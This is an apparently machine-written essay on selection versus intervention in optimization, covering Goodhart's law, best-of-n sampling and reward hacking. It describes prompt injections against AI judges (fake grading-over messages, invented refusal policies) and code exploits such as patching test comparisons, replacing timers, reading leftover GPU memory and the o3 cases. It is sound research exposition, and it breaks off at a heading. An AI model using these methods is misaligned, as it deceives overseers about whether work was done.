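# Whether selecting from a rich enough option space amounts to intervening on the world

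## Selection, control and intervention

Selection is the simplest kind of optimization. It consists of scoring a set of options and keeping the one with the best score. An employer who interviews six applicants and hires one is selecting, and so is a programmer who has a language model write fifty versions of a function and keeps the one that passes the most tests. Selection is reputed to be safe because comparing options seems to change neither the options nor anything around them. By contrast, a machine that acts to raise a score changes its surroundings at every step, perhaps in ways that nobody wanted.

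The reputation is harder to defend when the options are open-ended, such as text, computer programs, predictions or plans. A program has effects when a tester runs it, and a prediction can change how its readers act. The option space, which is all the options a process could produce and choose, may then include some that score well by changing whatever scores them. A rule that keeps the highest-scoring option does not exclude these. The question is when choosing such an option amounts to intervening on the world.

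The generator produces options; in the programmer's case, it is the language model. The evaluator scores each option, and may be a test suite, a human judge, a proof checker, or a reward model (a neural network trained to predict human ratings). The result is called a proxy score because it stands in for something else that people care about, such as software that works. An intervention changes the evaluator or the thing it measures, rather than finding an option that already scores well. An inert option changes neither, whether someone is scoring it or using it.

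### Demski's distinction

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), the usual starting point, distinguishes two kinds of process that the word "optimizer" conflates. Its model of selection is simulated annealing, a search algorithm that builds a candidate (a set of weights for a neural network, say), gets feedback on it, builds another, and after many rounds outputs one. Such a process can try any element of its search space and gets direct feedback on each one it tries. An element's quality does not depend on what the process tried before, and only the final output counts. The essay's model of control is a heat-seeking missile, which flies one path and so cannot try several impacts and keep the best. Its sensors supply partial information along the way, and each turn affects which turns remain possible. It gets full feedback only once, too late to use. *Control vs Selection*, a later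 post that adopts Demski's terms, gives the example of a builder who can either compare several blueprints and build only the favourite, or start construction and modify the house as it goes up.

Selection and control also differ in how one would measure them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed quantifying optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. For a selection process, that space is explicit, so one can compare the output with an element drawn at random. For the missile, one has to imagine the flights it did not make and decide what an unguided flight would have looked like.

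Demski offers no formal definition and finds problems with each candidate the essay considers. One candidate defines selection as optimization with perfect feedback. But stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, searches with imperfect feedback, and a thermostat with a flawless sensor would still be a controller. Another says that in selection, earlier choices do not affect how good later ones are. This is also true for a gambler at a row of slot machines with fixed odds, but Demski counts the gambler's problem as control because every pull wins or loses real money. Demski prefers a third definition, in which selection works offline, with only the end result mattering, while control works online, with each outcome mattering as it comes. Evolution by natural selection is a problem for this definition because Demski takes it to be obviously a selection process,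 yet it looks online.

The essay closes by asking whether selection and control are kinds of system or only kinds of analysis. A chess program selects when viewed from the inside, since it examines many moves and keeps the best, but viewed from the outside it controls, since it has to play one real game against one opponent. The distinction is still disputed. Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) treats a student's choice among career plans as selection and the later steering of the career as control. A commenter replied that the student gets only one career and is therefore controlling from the start, whereas a dancer who tries half a dozen dances for a coach and keeps the one the coach likes best is closer to selecting. The commenter sees the difference as a matter of degree that depends on how far removed the trial is from the performance that counts.

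Demski sets aside a complication that matters more here than any of these counterexamples. A designer could give a search an objective function that depends on the choices the search makes while it runs. Demski treats this as an odd case in decision theory and writes, "This doesn't seem that interesting for our purposes here." Setting it aside is reasonable for simulated annealing on a fixed function, but in a search over programs or plans, the objective can come to depend on the search's choices without anyone designing it that way, because some options can affect the machinery that computes the objective.

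### Goodhart's law, with and without an intervention

In 1975, writing about British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern in past statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) stated them more precisely in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

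Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind. If the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise, an option with a very high M probably has both a high G and a lucky draw of noise, so its G tends to be lower than its M. Height correlates with basketball ability, but the tallest person in a crowd is probably not the best player. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was that tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, likens the difference to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that Bayesian statistics can correct for regressional Goodhart, while extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate.

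Neither of these requires anyone to touch anything. Manheim and Garrabrant model them with a "regulator" who sets a threshold and admits only those states of a system whose measure exceeds it. Causal Goodhart does require touching. Somebody acts on the system, and the act itself breaks the link between measure and goal. A planner may have an accurate model of the wind in a valley and still go wrong, because many windmills in one place slow the wind. In the subtype that Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, the regulator sets the measure directly and leaves everything else alone, like a teacher who alters the marks. (The remaining mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, involves other agents with goals of their own, such as hopeful players who lie about their height.)

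Regressional and extremal failures belong with selection, and causal failures with intervention. Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is whether the failure goes away when one samples a world in which the proxy is high, instead of making the proxy high. *Goodhart Taxonomy* says that someone who picks an algorithm by its results on some test inputs need not worry about causal Goodhart, since the choice has no effect on how well the algorithm performs.

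The mapping is imperfect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart that can occur under selection alone. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting on its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would classify this as regressional or extremal failure, because nobody intervened. The disagreement is about labels, and Manheim and Garrabrant's usage is more helpful here because it reserves "causal" for cases where something is changed. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* raises a different objection, questioning whether the original law was about regressional failure. Goodhart's own wording, which refers to "control purposes", gives this objection some support.

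How much harm pure selection can do depends on how large the gap between the measure and the goal can be. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the gap's distribution determines which form holds. Long tails, where enormous errors are rare but not negligible, favour Goodhart's law.

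### Ten rooms and an eleventh

Suppose a lodger wants the warmest of ten rooms, measures each with the same thermometer, and takes the one with the highest reading. This search doesn't change the temperature of any room. Let the air temperatures vary around 19 °C with a standard deviation of one degree, and let each reading have a random error with the same standard deviation. On average, the highest reading is then about 21.2 °C and the air in that room is about 20.1 °C. The chosen room is cooler than its reading, which is regressional Goodhart, but still about a degree warmer than a room picked at random.

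Suppose the house also has an eleventh room. Its air is at 16 °C, but a small heater under the shelf makes a thermometer there read 35 °C. The lodger follows the same rule as before and takes the coldest room in the house. Nobody has cheated. The heater may have been there for years to dry gloves, the lodger didn't know about it, and the rule doesn't mention heaters. Yet the lodger has the same kind of false reading that a dishonest landlord would have produced on purpose.

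Going from ten options to eleven was enough to get there. David Manheim argues in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* that causal failures come from breaking something in the causal structure, which may take very little optimization. He gives the example of a cup of water. Filling it too full is going to an extreme, but someone who moves the cup against a wall to catch more water, and breaks it there, loses the water without going to any extreme.

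However, the lodger should have been safe by Garrabrant's test, because the lodger only sampled rooms and did nothing to push the reading up. One of the options already contained the intervention, which took effect when the lodger put the thermometer on the shelf.

A little notation makes this exact. Write the score as S(x, w), where x is the option and w is the state of the evaluator and of the world, so far as the score or the measured quantity depends on it. Selection is pure if w does not depend on x. Every option then meets the same w, and the rule picks the x that maximizes S(x, w) with w held fixed. If options can alter w, the rule instead maximizes S(x, w(x)), where w(x) is the state that x brings about. Let w₀ be the undisturbed state. The lead of one option x over an inert rival y then splits into two parts:

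S(x, w(x)) − S(y, w₀) = [S(x, w₀) − S(y, w₀)] + [S(x, w(x)) − S(x, w₀)]

The first bracket is the lead x would have if the evaluator were undisturbed, and the second is what x gains by disturbing it. The eleventh room leads the best of the other ten by 35 − 21.2 = 13.8 degrees. The first bracket contributes 16 − 21.2 = −5.2 degrees and the second contributes 35 − 16 = 19, so the room wins only because of the heater.

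Only what determines how options turn into scores belongs in w. For a thermometer, this includes its calibration and the condition that only the room's air warms the bulb. The rise of the column doesn't belong in w because it is the score, and it happens even when the thermometer is working properly. For other evaluators, w would include the code of a test suite or the opinions of a judge.

A similar notation exists in the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act so as to collect reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) writes the reward as R(S; Θ), where S is the state of the environment and Θ is the parameters of the reward function, which the agent may be able to change. The paper distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information that reaches it. The heater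 is an example of tampering with the information, because the thermometer itself works correctly. The paper also distinguishes tampering from "gaming", in which the agent collects unintended reward without changing the reward process. All of these are usually called reward hacking, which means getting a high proxy score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Evaluator tampering is the kind of reward hacking in which the option changes the evaluator's code, data or state.

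A sceptic could reply that the notation adds nothing, and for a single round of choice in which each option starts from the same w₀, this is mathematically correct. The function F(x) = S(x, w(x)) depends on x alone, the lodger maximizes it by pure selection, and the eleventh room is an ordinary extremal failure, where the measure diverges from the goal. But F fails once one visit affects the next. If the lodger carries the hot thermometer straight into another room, that room's reading will be too high. The scores then depend on the order of the visits, so no function of x alone describes them. F also obscures the remedy. A lodger who feared ordinary extremal error would check the thermometer against a better one at high temperatures, and the lodger's thermometer would pass. Holding it away from the shelf would help.

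### Three questions about an option

For any option x, the notation leads to three questions:

1. Does scoring x change w?
2. Does using x change w?
3. Does x win because of that change, or is the change only a side effect?

In the eleventh room, scoring changes w because measuring exposes the thermometer to the heater. This can happen whenever an evaluator has to do something with an option, such as run it or read it, to judge it.

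Using a selected option can change w even when scoring the options did not. Suppose a hostel announces which of its rooms will be warmest tonight, and forty guests crowd in and heat it. The announcement has changed the room's temperature without interfering with the thermometer, and it may have made itself true. Recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, can also change what they predict. According to *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), such a system can do better by improving its predictions or by changing its population of users until they are easier to predict. The system may have an incentive to change its users without acting on it, and a change in the training method can reveal that incentive in its behavior.

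We can ask whether x wins because of the change without attributing a motive to anything. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the point for natural selection with a toy. *From Toys to Games* describes it as a stack of platforms with holes that get narrower towards the base, and balls of several sizes and colours inside. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, shaking the toy leaves only green balls at the bottom. The toy has no intentions, but there is still a real difference between the balls' size, which got them there, and their colour, which only happened to go with it.

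Two formal accounts give ways to test for it. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good. In the paper's example, Bob burns down a garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money had been certain anyway, Bob would have left the garage alone, so he intended to collect it. He would still have lit the fire if the car's destruction had been certain anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect. The paper gives a behavioural version of intention so that it can be applied to systems whose inner states are in doubt. The same test can be applied to the lodger's rule. If an identical heater were put under the shelf in room four, that room would also read 35 °C and become just as good a choice,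 so the choice depended on the heating of the thermometer.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a related notion using causal diagrams. There is an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, expected utility would change if the decision stayed the same but X took the value it would have had under a different decision. A diagram permits such an incentive only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. Effects that do not influence utility do not count, however large they are. The criterion is somewhat broader than the question of why x won, since it also includes changes that raised the winner's score when it would have won without them. A path shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it would be.

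Side effects can be harmful, but selection produces them only by accident, whereas it repeatedly finds changes that raise the score. This difference also matters for design. Consider a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts can change the user's opinions, which affect clicks, so the system has an incentive to shift those opinions, for example because emotional users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues, who discuss this example, propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user as he or she was before reading the posts. Reading may still change the user's opinions, but the system no longer earns reward for this change.

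## Choosing the best of many sampled answers

Best-of-n applies the lodger's rule to language models. Someone puts the same question to a model n times, has a reward model or an AI judge score each of the n answers, and keeps the one with the highest score. The language model learns nothing from this and stays as it was. Developers use the method to answer questions and also inside the training of leading models, as Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*

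Choosing the best of many sampled answers is pure selection as long as the answers are only text and the evaluator stays the same. It can still fail, and how badly depends partly on how many answers are sampled but more on which answers the generator tends to produce.

### What n draws can reach

Let p(x) be the density with which the generator produces answer x, and suppose that the proxy score is continuous, so that ties don't occur. Let F(s) be the probability that a single draw scores s or less. For best-of-n to return an answer x with score s, one of the n draws must be x and the other n − 1 must all score lower. There are n places in the list where x could stand, so the output has the density

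q(x) = n · F(s)^(n−1) · p(x)

Since F(s) is at most 1, q(x) is at most n · p(x), so taking the best of 100 samples can make an answer at most 100 times as likely as it was. An answer at the very top of the scale becomes nearly 100 times as likely, while the probability of an answer with a median score becomes negligible.

Real models have a finite set of possible answers. For that case, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability of returning x as F(s)^n − F⁻(s)^n, where F⁻ counts only the answers that score strictly lower than x. The two bases differ by p(x) and neither exceeds 1, so the difference of their nth powers is again at most n · p(x). The same limit holds however the answers are scored, because best-of-n can only return an answer it has drawn, and n draws include x with probability at most n · p(x).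 It therefore holds even if the evaluator is biased or broken, or if one of the answers has tampered with it.

Researchers usually express the distance between q and p as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over answers drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. Putting in the density above gives log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log F(s) for the winning answer. The winner's F(s) is the largest of n numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average logarithm of such a maximum is −1/n. Therefore

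KL(q‖p) = log n − (n−1)/n

With natural logarithms, this is about 3.6 for n = 100 and about 12.8 for n = 1,000,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound for language models, although many papers had treated it as exact. If a model has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, however many draws one takes. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so rare that the n draws are unlikely to contain the same one twice.

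The formula doesn't depend on the score, so best-of-100 sampling gives a divergence of 3.6 whether the judge is excellent or only counts commas. A small divergence shows that the output has stayed fairly close to the generator's usual outputs, which is reassuring only if those usual outputs are good.

### How rare an exploit has to be

An exploit is an answer that gets a high score through a weakness in the evaluator or by changing the evaluator. Let p now be the probability that a single draw is an exploit of either kind. The probability that n draws include at least one exploit is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so best-of-n returns an exploit with at most that probability. The two probabilities are equal if exploits outscore all other answers.

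Suppose each sampled answer has probability p = 10⁻⁶ of being an exploit. The probability that the best of n answers is an exploit is then at most about 0.0001 for n = 100 and about 0.63 for n = 10⁶. If a more capable generator produces exploits with p = 10⁻³, the ceiling for n = 100 rises to about 0.095, almost a thousand times the earlier figure, even though the selection rule and n haven't changed.

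A measured value of p lies between these two. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) sampled a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, eight times on each of 21,845 mathematics problems. They looked for 14 kinds of empty answer that AI judges are known to accept, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Only 19 of the 174,760 answers were of these kinds, about one in 9,200. At that rate, a hundred draws would include at least one such answer about 1% of the time, and ten thousand draws about 66% of the time.

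The judge also has to accept the faulty answer. One judge in the study accepted the lone brace as correct on 63% of problems, while another, xVerify, accepted each string on at most 0.4%. Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's exposure as the rate at which the generator produces it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. They then trained models against seven judges. Exploitation developed in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of the 12. Training changes the generator and best-of-n does not, but in both cases the judge can only favor answers that the generator has produced. The experimenters had planted the patterns in the model's earlier training data, and control runs without planting showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

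The ceiling applies to a single question. A service that answers 10,000 questions and takes the best of 100 each time draws a million answers, so an exploit with p = 10⁻⁶ has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. The value of p also varies from question to question. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write the total risk as 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the value for question i, and note that a few questions often account for most of it. A test on a few hundred questions can easily miss those. But the largest pᵢ grows predictably with the number of questions, so the researchers could use 900 questions to forecast the risk over 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of their tests on dangerous misuse.

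None of this shows whether p rises with capability. A generator with a better model of its evaluator can produce text that exploits the evaluator's weaknesses. But it also produces better honest answers, which compete with the exploits for the top score, and good training may make exploits rarer. The arithmetic does show that the safety of best-of-n depends on a low p. If p is close to 1, the generator has already done the optimizing itself, and limiting n gives no protection because even a single draw is probably an exploit.

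### What selection does to errors in the score

Most bad choices involve no exploit in any dramatic sense. The score is simply off, as it was in the lodger's first ten rooms.

If the errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and are independent of true value, this does limited damage. In a house with a hundred ordinary rooms instead of ten, the lodger's highest reading would average about 22.5 °C, and the air in that room about 20.8 °C. With a million rooms, the figures would be 25.9 °C and 22.4 °C. Adding rooms widens the gap between the reading and the air temperature, but it also makes the chosen room warmer on average.

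Now let the errors have a long tail, also called a heavy one. Suppose that an error exceeds t degrees with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. Among a million rooms the largest error is then typically around 1,000 degrees, and it decides the contest alone. The room where it occurred is no warmer on average than any other, about 19 °C, so the lodger might as well have drawn lots. (A lodger would throw away a thermometer that read 1,000 °C. The scores of a reward model have no familiar scale, and an absurd one is harder to notice.)

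Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the effect of selecting for a high proxy score depends on the tails of the error and the true value. They write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is independent error, and consider the average of V when U exceeds a threshold t. If X has a sufficiently heavy tail and V a lighter one, the average of V returns to its level without selection as t grows, because a very high score is nearly always due to an extreme error alone. If the tail of X is lighter than any exponential, as a Gaussian tail is, and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit.

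A limit on KL divergence does not help in the heavy-tailed case. A model could very rarely produce an answer with an enormous score and behave normally otherwise, which would give it a high average score with almost no divergence. A bounded score would prevent this.

Kwa and colleagues had a real reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, score 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly Gaussian. They also ran a search that adjusted strings of text directly to raise the score. The best string it found scored 2.24, against 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary output, but the chat model would produce that string with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸². By the n · p(x) bound, best-of-n will never find it in practice, so a directed search can find a weakness within hours that sampling can't reach.

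The independence assumption is the weak point, and the paper acknowledges that it probably fails in practice. With independent errors, selection can do no worse than chance. The lodger's eleventh room was worse than chance because the coldest room had the largest error. Something similar happens to a judge, even one with light-tailed errors, if flattering answers tend to be wrong.

### More draws, worse answers

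*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set the pattern for experiments on this in 2022. It treated one reward model's scores as the true scores and trained smaller models to predict them. The experimenters then selected the answers that a smaller model scored highest and checked how the first model scored them. The true score rose at first, then fell with enough optimization.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that these curves can take only four shapes. As n increases, the expected true value under best-of-n may rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem's name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is too strong because the theorem allows steady improvement.

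In the main experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated 12,600 answers to each prompt. A reward model called AlpacaRM provided the scores treated as true, and much smaller Pythia models served as imperfect evaluators. With some of these evaluators, the AlpacaRM score of the selected answer rose and then fell as n, the number of sampled answers, grew. With others, selection lowered the score from the start, so it was best not to select at all. A simpler experiment used 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the top-scoring 5%, but greedy selection still did noticeably worse from about n = 50. This is expected, because fifty draws include at least one answer from the top 5% about 92% of the time.

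One remedy is to limit how strongly the proxy score influences the choice. This can be done by sampling the number of answers, n, at which true value peaks, or by using soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and then picks one at random with probabilities proportional to e^(λ · score). At λ = 0 the scores have no influence, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. The HedgeTune algorithm finds the best setting from a sample of answers whose proxy and true scores are both known. This works well for common errors, but an exploit that occurs with probability 10⁻⁶ per answer will almost certainly be missing from a calibration sample of 12,600 answers, so the algorithm cannot allow for it.

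Another family of remedies, called pessimism, involves discounting high scores where the evaluator had little data to learn from. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n over-optimizes once n is large enough, even if the reward model's average error on the generator's typical answers is small, because that average reveals little about the rare answers that a large n brings in. Their alternative raises the probability of an answer only in proportion to its score, and provably does not get worse with more draws. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that developers mostly care about win rate, which is how often people or a strong model prefer the output to a reference answer. By that standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method, though they agree that it still goes wrong when n is too large. (Block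 is an author of both papers.) Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, make the selection rule more cautious on questions where many answers score near the maximum and bolder where high scores are scarce. In their tests, with n up to 1,024, best-of-n eventually lost accuracy, while a uniformly cautious rule stopped improving early.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) provides the clearest measurements. Its method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network's prediction error is large when an answer is unlike those it has seen, so the method subtracts a multiple of that error from the answer's score. The generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and n, the number of sampled answers, ran from 1 to 512. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

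| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On BigBench-Hard, when the reward model chose the best of 512 answers, almost none of its choices were correct. The penalty prevented most of this drop in accuracy, although the small network had trained only on GSM8K. On the two harder tests, the penalty alone worked best, and adding the reward model's scores lowered accuracy. For example, on a question about three people's laundry, the generator wrote a long step-by-step solution that halved the wrong person's load. The reward model ranked this solution first of 1,000 answers, and with the penalty it fell to 996th.

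A wordy mistake about laundry doesn't change the reward model. Mistakes like this are regressional and extremal failures, and they show that selection with a fixed evaluator can produce bad results without any intervention. Whether the penalty would also stop a deliberate exploit again depends on p, because the small network learns from the generator's own answers and would come to treat an exploit as ordinary if the generator produced it often.

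### Answers that address the judge

An AI judge is a language model that reads its instructions and a candidate answer in one stream. Besides looking impressive, the answer can influence the judge by including instructions of its own, which security researchers call prompt injection.

In an early study, *Exploring the Robustness of Model-Graded Evaluations and Automated Interpretability*, Lermen and Kvapil (2023) added such text to answers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then graded. A plain request for top marks raised GPT-3.5's average rating of some jokes from 2.9 to 4.1 out of 5. The request did not work on GPT-4, but GPT-4 gave all ten jokes a 5 when the added text falsely said that the grading was over and asked for the sum of 3 and 2. In an arithmetic test, adding a fake end-of-submission marker, followed by a much easier problem and its solution, raised the pass rate from 8 in 15 to 14 in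 15.

Judges have since improved, but unevenly. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tried 15 attacks on ten judge models and found that no model family consistently resisted them, though a commercial judge on Alibaba's cloud platform withstood the standard attacks fairly well. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) found that AI reviewers of scientific papers, including Claude Haiku 4.5, gave scores closer to acceptance when a paper contained manipulative text. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), an automated search for effective wording succeeded in up to 73.8% of attempts, and a judge's susceptibility depended on its model family and alignment training as well as its size.

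People designed all these attacks, so the success rates measure how often the attacks work on a judge, not how often a generator would attempt them. In two other 2026 experiments, models learned attacks through training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, to earn high scores from a judge that reasons before scoring. The model learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add an assessment praising the refusal. This strategy worked on the much larger gpt-oss-120b and on GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's output to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark. The judge's instructions already included a rule against such manipulation.

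*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a less obvious case, in which a Gemma model was trained on school mathematics against a judge that had no reference solutions. In three of five runs, the judge came to approve more answers, in one case 81% instead of 65%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 24%. The answers from these runs also misled a second judge from a different model family. Training had made persuasive wrong answers more probable, so the n · p(x) limit for the original generator no longer applied. This report later discusses how repeated selection does this.

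### A bad input or an intervention

One can argue that none of these answers intervenes on the judge, because an AI judge is a fixed function from text to scores. Reading an invented policy does not change its weights or instructions. In the notation S(x, w), the weights and instructions are w, and the invented policy is just an x for which the function gives a silly result. Lyu and colleagues treat judges this way. They measured once, before training, how often each judge accepted each string, and those fixed rates helped predict which string would spread.

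On the opposite view, an answer can change w within a single judgement, because a judge may start reading with certain criteria and finish with others that the answer supplied. A human judge's opinions belong in w, and changing the judge's idea of the rules would change the judge. By the same reasoning, the criteria an AI judge applies when scoring belong in w too. The invented policy changed those criteria, and the arithmetic injection changed which problem the judge was marking.

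This view needs a limit, because every answer changes the internal state of a judge that reads it. Even a correct proof does so, by showing that the theorem is true. If all such changes counted, every answer would be an intervention and the word would be useless. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes short phrases that inflate the score of almost any text they are pasted into. But raising the scores of other answers is not enough to show that a passage changes the judge's criteria, because a judge that already favors longer answers would reward any added paragraph.

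A better test is to fix the standard before the judge sees the answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* did this by having the judge solve each problem before seeing the candidate's solution. Training against this judge produced no inflation, and it approved only about 0.5% of wrong answers, so the earlier gains seem to have depended on the answer influencing what the judge thought was correct. The lone brace, by contrast, was just a bad input, because the judges that accepted it already had the correct solution and a brace doesn't propose another.

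If the judge starts afresh with every answer, the same answer wins on either view and the n · p(x) limit holds, but the two views call for different remedies. If the problem is bad inputs, the judge needs more training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that additional training examples greatly reduced the acceptance of near-empty answers. If the answer instead changes the judge's criteria, the remedy is to keep the standard where the answer cannot alter it.

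The first view fails when a judge reads several answers together or keeps notes from one to the next. A sentence in one answer can then lower a rival's score, so an answer can win by changing how the judge evaluates the others.

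## Programs that must be run to be scored

A program can do far more to its evaluator than a sentence can. A test suite checks a sorting function by running it on some lists and comparing its output with the right answers. While the function runs, it can do anything its environment permits, such as opening files, overwriting other functions or changing the clock. Every candidate runs before one is chosen, so even the rejected candidates can do these things.

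Reading code is not always a substitute for running it. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, recall the classical computer science result that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. Machine-checked proofs can establish some properties without running the code, as a later section explains, but most evaluators of code run it. The risk is greater with agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. NIST, the US standards agency, considers gaming a particularly acute problem in evaluations of agents, because agents can often write and execute code.

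### Three ways to pass without doing the job

Suppose a test suite runs a sorting function on ten lists and counts how many it sorts correctly. An honest function with a small bug gets nine right. Three other functions score ten:

- A short-list function can only sort lists of up to 100 numbers, but the suite contains no longer list.
- A copying function opens the file of expected outputs and returns the right answer from it.
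- A patching function returns nonsense and replaces the code that compares outputs, so that every comparison reports a match.

The short-list function satisfies a weak test, and the copying function reads the evaluator's data. Neither changes the evaluator's state, w, although the copying function's output depends on w in a way nobody intended. Only the patching function changes w, so it is the only one that commits evaluator tampering. Its lead over the honest function is 10 − 9 = 1, which the earlier formula splits into (0 − 9) + (10 − 0). It would trail by nine with an undisturbed evaluator, and it gains ten by disturbing it. Stopping the evaluator's clock or altering its records would also be tampering.

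These functions need different repairs. A test with a longer list would expose the short-list function, and the copying function would fail if it could not read the file. Neither repair would stop the patching function, which passes any added test as long as it can change the comparison code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which catalogues reward hacking by agents that repair software, similarly distinguishes among code that fits only the visible tests, changes to the expected outputs, and changes to the software that runs the tests.

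Some programs are borderline cases of tampering with the scoring process. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in 2025 by an organization that evaluates AI models, describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 model had to return an array of numbers. It instead returned an object with its own comparison rule, which made it equal to everything. The evaluator's files stayed the same, but its check of whether the output equalled the right answer now used the candidate's rule. This is best counted as tampering, because the meaning of "equal" is part of how options are scored.

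### A kernel that computes nothing

Many of the known examples are kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. KernelBench is a set of 250 tasks. Each task supplies an operation written in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and the goal is to write a kernel that produces the same output faster. The evaluator runs and times both versions and checks the kernel's output against the PyTorch version's.

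Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists tricks that models have used on these tasks, including a kernel that does nothing. Such a kernel can pass because the reference runs first and leaves the correct answer in a block of GPU memory, which the evaluator then releases without erasing. When the candidate needs somewhere to put its output, it gets the same block and writes nothing there. The evaluator reads the block, finds the correct answer, and passes the kernel, which is also extremely fast.

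The kernel does nothing, so it has not tampered with anything. The right answer was in the block only because the evaluator had put it there. This is the same kind of exploit as the copying function, although the kernel contains no instruction to copy. The kernel would fail if the evaluator wiped the block first or ran the candidate before the reference.

A kernel can also look fast because of how the evaluator measures time. A GPU runs jobs in separate queues, called streams, and a kernel that computes in one stream while the evaluator times another seems to take almost no time. This test is weak because the clock works correctly but times the wrong stream. If the program changes the clock itself, that is tampering. KernelBench's evaluator took the time from an ordinary Python function, and *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026)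 points out that a candidate could replace that function with one that always returned zero, which would make its measured speed-up infinite.

Since the speed-up is the reference's time divided by the candidate's, slowing the reference also raises it. Zhong and colleagues told a model to attack the evaluator on one task and let it read the evaluator's source code. The model located the reference program in memory and made it do extra work before each timed call, which produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. No model came up with this method in 49 attempts without the source code.

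A single program may use several of these methods. When METR asked o3 for a fast kernel, o3 wrote a program that searched the running evaluator for the reference answer and returned it, which is reading. The program also disabled the step that makes the clock wait for the GPU to finish, which is tampering.

Some programs that look suspicious are correct. A few KernelBench tasks reduced to a constant, such as the mean of a softmax, an operation that turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1. The mean is 1/n whatever the input, so a program that ignores its input and returns 1/n is correct and very fast. The flaw is in the task, and an evaluator would be wrong to call the answer cheating. METR filtered out tasks of this kind when it re-evaluated the benchmark.

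### Two systems from Sakana AI

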